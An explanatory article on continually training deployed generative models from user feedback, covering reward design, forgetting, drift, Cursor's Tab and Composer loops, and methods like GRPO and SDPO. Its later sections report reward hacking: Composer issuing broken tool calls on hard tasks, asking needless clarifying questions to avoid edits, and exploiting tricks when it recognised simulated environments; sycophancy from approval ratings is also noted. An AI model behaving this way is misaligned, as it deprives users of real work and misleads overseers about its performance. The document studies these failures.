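# Updating a deployed generative model from user interactions: forgetting, drift and evaluation

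## What it means to update a deployed model from its users

A generative model is a program that produces text, code or images in response to a request. Most companies that offer one train it, release it under a version number and leave it unchanged until the next release. Some companies keep training the model after release. They log what users do with its outputs, train a new version on those logs, test it and serve it to the same users in place of the old one. They then repeat the process.

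*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is one of the clearest accounts of updating a deployed model from its users. It describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates Composer, its model for writing and editing code. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into scores, uses the scores to calculate how to adjust the model, and tests the adjusted model for regressions, which are things the old version did correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the tests go well, Cursor deploys the new version.

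A deployed model's traffic is the requests that users send to it. The incumbent is the version now serving those requests, and the candidate is a newly trained version that may replace it. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), an operator serves an incumbent f₀ on traffic with distribution P, and an update replaces f₀ with a candidate f₁.

### What training changes

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights stay fixed throughout this process (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). A user's corrections during a conversation therefore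 don't change the weights. They change only in training, when an algorithm adjusts them in many small steps to reduce some measure of error.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned its general abilities, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains the output that the model should imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. This method suits data from users because it doesn't require an example of a good output, and someone who rejects a suggestion has shown that it was bad without writing a better one. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The incumbent and the candidate are both checkpoints, so a company that keeps its old ones can run them again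 later.

To measure how far a candidate has moved from the incumbent, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) ).

Suppose a coding model, given a vague request, either edits the code at once or asks a question first. The incumbent does each half the time, while the candidate edits 90% of the time and asks 10%. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the candidate from the incumbent is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. Two identical distributions give zero. The order matters, and swapping the two models here gives 0.51. KL divergence can also be used in training to discourage a new version from moving far from a reference version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers do this for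 chat models in social apps. Their reinforcement learning maximises an objective that favours high-reward outputs and subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can move every weight in the model, and Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights in this way. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the layer computes with

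W + BA.

A matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many as W. The product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it can be added to W. However, the adapter responds to the layer's input only along 16 directions, set by the rows of A, and can change the output only along 16 directions, set by the columns of B. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the model is unchanged before the first step.

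An adapter is a small file that engineers can load, swap or remove, and removing it restores the original model exactly. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built an experimental loop on this property. A small frozen language model worked through 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. Each night the program trained a rank-8 adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and the model used the new adapter the next morning. Although the original weights W stay frozen, the model's behaviour can still change even on inputs unrelated to the new training, because every input passes through W plus the adapter's update BA. The share of parameters that are trainable, 0.8%, therefore does not indicate how many answers will change.

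### Changing behaviour without training

Much of what users experience as a model "learning" involves no training. A company can rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It can store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, which many products call memory. It can search a collection of documents and place the relevant passages before the user's request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Krishnamurthy groups retrieval with in-context learning, in which a few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to handle a new task, because both leave the weights unchanged. Their effect lasts only while the text is in the context window, the recent text that the model can take into account. When early parts of a long conversation drop out of that window, the model appears to forget them, but its weights have not changed.

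One product can use both kinds of change. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system that sorts an image model's failures by cause. If the model lacks knowledge, the system gathers training data that supplies it. If reinforcement learning has left the model misaligned with what people want, the system adjusts the rewards. If the model has the ability but misread the request, the system improves a separate component that rewrites users' prompts and leaves the image model unchanged. In each case, users see a better picture but cannot tell which repair produced it.

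### Forgetting, drift and changing traffic

Suppose a coding assistant completes 80% of its users' tasks one month and 75% the next. The model may have lost an ability. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new, for example when weeks of training on Python make a model worse at Fortran.

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how a model acts over successive updates. It can lower the model's test scores, but a model can also become wordier, flatter users more, or ask more questions before it starts work while its scores stay the same.

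The success rate on live traffic can also fall when the model hasn't changed, because it is an average over P and P can change. Suppose a model completes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If a quarter of the tasks are hard, it completes 80% overall. If three in eight are hard, the same weights complete 75%. Running an old checkpoint on current tasks can help identify the cause. If last month's version also completes only 75% of this month's tasks, the traffic has changed and the update probably didn't cause the drop.

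These causes are hard to separate in practice because the model influences its own traffic. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system that changes what its users prefer by repeatedly suggesting certain content. Programmers who find that an assistant handles large tasks well will presumably start giving it larger ones.

### Whether to update the weights at all

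Behdin and colleagues also make the fullest case for learning after deployment. They argue against a practice they call train-then-fix, in which engineers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance has dropped too far. Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for the system to find an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the resources it has, and a reward signal keeps arriving after release. In that setting, no fixed policy stays best in every situation the system will meet, and the reward shows where the current policy falls short. A system that stops learning therefore gives up performance it could have had.

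They give four reasons why the world keeps changing. The system's own actions alter it, outside conditions such as seasons or markets shift, the operators revise their goals, and situations arise that training did not cover. They exempt cases where an optimal policy can be found. For example, a checkers program that has provably solved the game does not need to learn any more.

Their production cases are less decisive than their argument. One is Cursor Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. On equal traffic, those figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users benefited mainly from seeing fewer bad ones. The comparison covers only one new version and its predecessor, so it cannot show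 that constant updating beats retraining on the same logs once a month. The other case is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers to riders learns from each outcome and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue, but a matching system has far fewer unrelated abilities to lose than a language model does.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives more direct evidence that gains can build up over repeated updates. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on curated outputs of its earlier versions. Within five generations, it solved more than twice as many planning problems as the original in each of the three domains tested. The curation mattered because it kept bad outputs out of the training data.

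The first argument for freezing the weights is that a company can test a fixed model at length, list its failures, and still rely on that list a week later. Every update puts some of that work in doubt. The company can also supply much of what changes in the world, such as new facts, prices or rules, through the model's context instead of its weights. An engineer can read, correct or delete a retrieved document, but can't do the same to a fact spread across billions of weights.

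Behdin and colleagues answer that fixed policies are not safer, because they either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks. This is a good argument against a system that nobody updates, but a much weaker one against a model with frozen weights that is given fresh documents, since that system does adapt. They partly concede this, writing that in-context learning can count as a form of continual learning, though it remains open whether a finite context window is enough for a system to explore and to work out which of its actions earned a reward. They also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, and object mainly to humans deciding when it happens. By that standard, even Cursor's loop is very fast retraining, since it involves engineers and tests.

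A judgement that shows up only as a statistical pattern over many users is hard to put into text. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and has to decide when to suggest nothing. No prompt could hold all the evidence from those requests. A company could leave the model unchanged and train a small filter to hide weak suggestions, as GitHub did for its Copilot assistant. Jackson and colleagues preferred to train Tab itself, so that the decision could use everything the model had already inferred about the code. Retrieval therefore seems better for facts that change and that someone may need to check, and training for habits and thresholds.

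All of this assumes a reward worth learning from, and Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to signals that can be trusted. That condition is hard to meet. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had completed their task. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The customers were simulated and the models were very small, so the figure should not be applied to any product, although real customers also thank assistants for failed work.

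### How often systems update, and which kinds

Known intervals between updates run from hours to months. Cursor reports about two hours for Tab and five for Composer, while Meta released eight public versions of its social chat model between August 2024 and April 2025, or roughly one a month. Nie and colleagues tested each of those versions for seven days on randomly chosen users, so the test alone rules out a daily cycle. Krishnamurthy puts the usual cycle for deployed language models at weeks to months but cites no data, and Jackson and colleagues write that most other providers release a new model every few months.

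The best-documented loops all involve language models. The published cases for image models each lack some part of the loop or evidence that it works. The closest is Qwen-Image-2.0, for which the Qwen Team describes a closed cycle: feedback from online users helps select failures, the system starts the next training round automatically, and the new checkpoint goes back for evaluation and deployment. The report doesn't give the time between rounds or any measurement of what the user feedback contributed.

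Advertising offers two partial cases. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used clicks on live ads at the Chinese retailer JD.com to train a model that takes an ad as input and proposes edits in words. A separate image model, which they did not train, made the edits. After a single round of training on clicks, the edited ads had a click-through rate 6.86% higher than that of the originals. In *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator over repeated rounds at the shopping platform Shopee, using a LoRA adapter to generate backgrounds behind products. A frozen click-prediction model chose the training images, so no fresh clicks were added between rounds.

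Midjourney, which sells an image generator, asks its users to judge images before a release. In *V8 Rating Party!*, the company invited them to pick the more beautiful of two images, and in *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, it collected another day of ratings to see whether it could improve how the unfinished model draws text. Meta's chat models also produce pictures, but by calling a separate image generator. Nie and colleagues' training teaches the chat model when to call the generator and what to ask for.

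## How user behaviour becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every output it trains on, and users rarely supply one. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, press a key, undo an edit, complain, or leave. The company has to decide which of these actions to log and what reward to give each.

### Ratings

The most direct signal is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside each answer. A click shows whether that user liked the answer at that moment, but few users click. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

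Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so raters may differ from other users, and a change in who rates can change the average rating even if the model stays the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Among these, conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude, became more common over time, but the researchers could not rule out that different people had started rating.

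They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, but a rating collected when the answer appears cannot reflect that regret. Approval is therefore a poor measure of benefit. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward in 2025 appears to have helped make ChatGPT more flattering.

### Accepted suggestions and surviving edits

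A code editor collects far denser feedback, because a programmer does something after every suggestion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the accept rate as the number of suggestions accepted by pressing Tab divided by the number shown. It counts a cancellation only when the programmer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, because these actions are more likely than continued typing to signal annoyance. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the open-source reinforcement learning framework RLinf, uses a harsher rule, under which a suggestion is rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Ignoring a suggestion and continuing to type therefore counts as a rejection under this rule, but not as a cancellation under the first paper's definition.

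Acceptance measures whether a suggestion looked worth inserting, not whether it was right. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) reports that students sometimes typed out a suggestion by hand instead of inserting it. In 53 of 71 such cases, the student changed the code immediately afterwards. RLinf's rule would log most of these cases as rejections, although the student had used the suggestion.

Acceptance also depends on the developer and the timing. According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted many before, and to come longer after the previous suggestion. A reward based on acceptance therefore reflects the developer's habits as well as the quality of the suggestion.

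Some companies also check whether an edit is still in the codebase some time later, which catches code that a programmer accepts and then deletes. However, unnoticed bugs also survive, and programmers remove sound edits when their plans change. The check also has to fit the training schedule. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that surfaces the following week comes too late for that cycle's reward.

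### Follow-up messages and regenerated answers

Chat users often have nothing to accept, so their next message has to serve as the signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort complaints into four types: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing. They hand-labelled every follow-up message in 109 public conversations. In the subset drawn from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, 30 of 34 second user messages contained feedback.

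Praise is much rarer, at 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because satisfied users often just end the conversation. Using praise as a reward can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused, to encourage it to keep doing so.

A company with millions of conversations needs a program to find the complaints, and that program makes its own errors. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback that people had marked in full conversations, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Newer models presumably do better. Nam and colleagues used a model to judge the emotional tone of developers' messages, and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as received a rating. The model's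 labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases they checked. It often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they removed the error text first. Even a perfect label would only record how the user felt. As Nam and colleagues point out, a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

Many chat products also have a button that generates a new answer to the same request. A click suggests that the old answer fell short, but the user may only want a second version to compare. Evidence for this signal is limited. Nam and colleagues suggest that researchers could test high regeneration rates, as a possible sign of trouble, against emotional tone, but they report no such test.

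### Whether complaints help in training

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from the original request alone. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. With WildChat data, including the complaints raised Vicuna-7b's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. It lowered the model's score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, from 27.97 to 23.38. Mistral-7B also gained on MT-Bench, but its WildBench score fell from 51.66 to 31.80. One explanation the researchers offer is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which hurts when the request is already clear.

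Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the scoring is partly at fault. They had a larger and a smaller model revise faulty answers, with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They then asked a strong language model to pick the better revision in cases where only the one informed by the complaint had fixed the problem. It picked the fixed answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge, such as MT-Bench and WildBench, could therefore miss real improvements.

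The researchers' figures for real conversations are less reliable than they appear, because a language model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed poorly with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.81 for answers in which the researchers had planted an error. On those answers, simulated feedback raised the fix rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller. Complaints therefore clearly help a model correct the answer they refer to. The researchers did not train the models' weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other requests.

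User behaviour often should not become a reward. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is telling the assistant about themselves, but a weight update based on that message would change the recipes other people get.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid turning the complaint into a single good-or-bad score. They run the model a second time on the same conversation x, now with the user's next message o included, and check how the probability of each token yᵢ in the original answer changes:

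Aᵢ = log( π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ).

Here π is the model's probability for the token and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects, the extra words become less probable when the model is given the objection, so their Aᵢ is negative. Training then makes those words less likely in future but can leave the probability of "yes" unchanged.

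The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for instance from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts, and the other two models changed by less than two points on every test. The gains were mostly small and came from one round of training on old logs, whose answers other models had written. Training on raw conversations can therefore improve a model, but the experiment did not test whether the improvement continues when a company repeats the process every day.

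### Cursor Tab's reward

Cursor Tab has an easier problem, because nearly every suggestion ends in an acceptance or a rejection. Jackson and colleagues explain its reward with a simplified example. Suppose that Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

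0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows those suggestions and withholds the rest. For any other threshold t, the rewards are 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The model never has to output its estimate of p. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

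Training raises the average reward by a method called the policy gradient. The policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions, which gives action a the probability π(a | s) in situation s. For Tab, s is the state of the user's code, and a is a particular suggestion or none. The model acts partly at random, and the system observes the reward R(s, a) for each action. If θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the average reward, then

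∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ].

∇ gives the direction to move the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is the average over situations and over actions drawn from the policy. For each logged suggestion, the computer finds the direction that makes the suggestion more likely, multiplies that direction by the reward, and averages the results over the batch. A negative reward reverses the direction.

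Suppose the model has one possible suggestion and shows it with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the only number that training adjusts. If users accept the suggestion with probability p when they see it, the formula gives an average push on z of q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). With q = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the push is +0.0375, so the model will show the suggestion more often. With p = 0.1, it is −0.0375. But if the model shows the suggestion only 1% of the time, the push for p = 0.4 shrinks to about 0.0015. A model that rarely suggests some kind of edit therefore gets little feedback on it, and learns very slowly to suggest it more often even when users would accept it.

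The formula averages over actions of the policy being trained. After one update, the logged suggestions come from an older policy, so the estimate is no longer exact. Cursor therefore deploys each new checkpoint to collect on-policy data (outputs from the version being trained), which may also help limit forgetting.

This reward favours the pattern Cursor reported for the new Tab model, which made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor doesn't publish the old accept rate, but suppose it was 30%. Of every 100 suggestions, users accepted 30 and rejected 70, which gives 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5 points under the simplified reward. In the same situations, the new model would show 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49, for about 10.6 points. The reward would more than double while users accepted almost the same number of suggestions, because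 it subtracts points for each rejected suggestion. Whether that makes Tab more useful depends on whether a rejected suggestion bothers users a third as much as an accepted one helps them.

RLinf's developers reproduced this kind of loop with open software, but they had too few real users to supply the rewards, so they used a language model to score the completions. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of ten. The experiment shows that the training method works with one scored answer per request, but it did not test whether real acceptances make a good reward.

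### Composer's real-time reinforcement learning

Composer does longer jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated tasks, where a program can often check the result. Jackson and colleagues explain that the computer is easy to simulate but the person giving the instructions is not. Cursor added what it calls real-time reinforcement learning, which uses real sessions and so needs no simulated user.

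Each five-hour cycle starts with software in the editor recording how users respond to the current checkpoint. It ends with a new version for people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

Cursor adjusts every weight in each update, not just a LoRA adapter, and has to send the new model to servers around the world several times a day. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how this works for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the system sends the compressed difference from the last version, which is a few gigabytes. The report describes this method for simulated training, but the live loop uses the same technology, according to Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor thus avoids the large transfers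 that are one reason to prefer adapters. A full update can't be removed as easily as an adapter, although Cursor can still go back to an old checkpoint.

Before release, Cursor runs each candidate through tests that include CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. A typical task has a short, vague description (median 390 characters) and requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. On the third edition of CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The tasks resemble real work more than those in most benchmarks do, but they come from people who build Cursor, while the training loop uses data from everyone who uses it. A candidate could therefore get worse at a kind of programming that Cursor's engineers don't do and still pass.

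In A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions, Jackson and colleagues measured these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All the measures improved modestly. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test, so it is hard to tell how much a single cycle contributes. Because part of the reward also comes from the model's edits, the persistence figure may be close to what the training was already maximising. It is also weak evidence of whether the surviving code was correct.

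Learning from live use is also inefficient. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, and training compares the attempts. A real user's request produces only one attempt, so the system cannot easily tell a bad attempt from a hard task. This is one reason each update needs so much data. Cassano adds that the training hardware sits idle for long periods while it waits for new data. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people who dislike it will stop using it and stop giving feedback. Live training therefore refines a model that other methods have built. Cursor trained its next version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

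The latest detailed account of the live loop is Cassano's, from spring 2026. He said that Cursor found moments when a user was "happy or sad" about an output and shipped a new version every few hours, but he declined to describe the reward. He expected the time between versions to shrink further, then grow again as Composer took on longer tasks.

The published results all date from before SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company, Anysphere. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

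### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from the live loop.

Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which are instructions such as "read this file" or "run this command". Some calls are malformed and fail. Cursor at first discarded these examples from the training data, which seems reasonable because a malformed call is weak evidence of the code's quality. Composer then began to issue malformed calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

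Cursor's model learned to make broken tool calls on hard tasks because a failed attempt received a negative reward and a broken call received none. The policy gradient could strengthen this habit even though no example rewarded it. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and training makes them less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, the lost probability moves to other actions, including broken calls, whose probability training never directly lowers. On easy tasks, valid attempts earn positive rewards and become more probable, which makes broken calls less probable. The model can therefore learn to break its calls selectively without any plan to deceive. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

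The other hack was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking such questions. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until engineers noticed the trend on a monitoring chart and changed the reward.

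Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, and there it works as intended. When the chance that the user will accept a suggestion is above 25%, showing it has a positive expected reward, so the incentive switches from staying silent to showing it. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in Composer's reward, which they don't describe, kept its incentive from ever reversing in this way. An unnecessary question also burdens the user more than silence does, since they have to read it, answer it and wait, and the reward evidently didn't penalise that enough.

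### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a mistake. But they argue that hacks are harder to sustain there than in a simulation, where cheating just raises the model's score. Real users who need working code will object, which turns each hack into a kind of bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model.

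Cassano says that Composer can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that raise its reward there. Training on real sessions removes that difference. Users also react to far more than a benchmark's designers can list in advance.

The claim that holds "by definition" doesn't help, however, because a reward hack is a case in which the reward fails to capture what users want. Neither of the two hacks is an example of users catching the problem, either. People who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had thrown those examples away, so their annoyance never affected training. Cursor's engineers found the clarifying-question hack on a chart. The reported A/B test figures might even have improved as that hack spread. If persistence is measured as a share of the edits made, a model that avoids risky edits will raise it, and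 a user who politely answers a needless question has not sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

Engineers can watch simulated training in the same way. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor's researchers noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at other times using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools. *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that they add further rewards when they see such behaviour. Engineers can therefore catch a model exploiting a loophole without relying on real users, as Cursor's researchers did in these examples.

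The argument is weakest for faults that users cannot see and faults that they like. Programmers will object to an assistant that stops editing, but not to a bug they haven't found, and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially harmful received more approval than average. Longer tasks may help with hidden bugs, because a user who has had time to run the code can report more than one who has only glanced at it. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return every few hours and judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit, which would give the system fewer but clearer signals.

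## The update cycle, from logged conversations to new weights

After choosing a reward, a company has to turn its logs into a new version of the model while people keep using the old one. It filters the logs, draws a sample, scores each answer, trains on the scores and loads the result into the running server. This is difficult because each live conversation happens only once, and the model may have changed by the time that conversation is used for training.

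### Filtering, sampling and scoring

Raw logs contain private details, near-identical requests and conversations a company would not want its model to learn from. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta filters these logs for its social chat models. After a privacy and safety filter, a separate model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar prompts. The system removes prompts whose embeddings are very close together, then applies quotas. At least 10% of the samples must be first turns of a conversation, and no AI character may supply more than 3%. Without that cap, a few popular characters could dominate the training of a model that also has to play all the others.

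In their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations that a filter had picked because they contained feedback. To test the filter's effect, they also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random conversations. With the random conversations, the model's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and on hard maths and coding prompts a gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 0.6.

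*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a judge model scores each answer after reading the user's next message. The judge runs on its own server, so nobody has to wait for it. In such a design, the last answer in a conversation never gets a score, even if the user left satisfied.

### Why a live conversation gives only one attempt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for simulated tasks, needs several attempts at the same task. *SAPO* (2026) sets out the calculation. If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_N, attempt i gets the advantage

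Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The advantage replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient, so it determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt. If four attempts at fixing a bug receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. On an easier bug with three successes and one failure, each success has only +0.58 and the failure has −1.73. Comparing attempts at the same task corrects for its difficulty.

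In a live conversation N is 1, so the mean equals the only reward, the numerator is always zero, and the model learns nothing. The server could generate three more answers, but the user reacted only to the one on the screen. The server can't recreate the situation either, because by then the user has read the answer, changed the file or left. A reward model could score the unseen answers, but the company would then be training on predicted reactions instead of real ones.

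Methods that work with one attempt estimate the expected reward in some other way. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. REINFORCE++ compares each reward with the others in the batch, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running estimate from one batch to the next. Wang and colleagues use the reward itself as the advantage.

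All of these are cruder than comparing attempts at the same task. If half the answers in a batch succeed, subtracting the batch average gives every failure a score of −0.5, whether the model usually solves that task or almost never does. The errors partly cancel out over many conversations.

### Learning from the text of the feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* for problems whose answers a computer can check. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied it to users' complaints by having the model re-score each token of its own answer with the user's reply in view.

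In one of their examples, a request x asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the answer y contains range(1, n + 1), and the feedback f says not to include n. With f in view, the end of the range becomes less probable, while most other tokens barely change. Training then minimises

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎), π(· | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) ).

The first distribution is the model's ordinary prediction for the next token, and the second is its prediction when the feedback is included in its context. The program holds the second distribution fixed, so the update moves the first towards it.

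On 131 programming-contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The model trained on the same problems, with half of the tests held back for scoring, so these figures don't measure success on new problems. When one of the model's several attempts at a problem succeeded, the program added it to the feedback for the failed attempts, which can't be done in live use. After 60 steps, accuracy was 48.3% with successful attempts in the feedback and 39.9% with only the test output.

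SDPO also needs a model that can interpret feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the model supplies its own training target, its errors can reinforce themselves. When Hübotter and colleagues computed the target from the latest weights, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. When they used a slowly moving average of past weights instead, accuracy peaked at 49.3%.

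### Stale data

Users keep talking to the incumbent while the trainer works on the candidate, so some of the data comes from an older version by the time training uses it. A company with little traffic may also want to use each conversation several times. The standard correction multiplies each example by the importance ratio

ρ = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x),

where π_old is the version that wrote the answer and π_new the one in training. If the old version gave an answer 50% of the time and the new one would give it 10% of the time, the logs contain five times too many examples of it, and ρ = 0.2 removes the excess. In general, averaging ρR over the old version's answers gives Σ π_old · (π_new / π_old) · R = Σ π_new · R, the average reward of the new version.

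The server has to record each token's probability when it generates the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues could not use the ratio, because their logs of other models' answers contained no probabilities.

The ratio can also become very large. If an answer's probability has risen from 1% to 20%, one example counts 20 times, and a few such examples can dominate a batch. PPO and GRPO therefore clip the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, and maximise

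min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A ).

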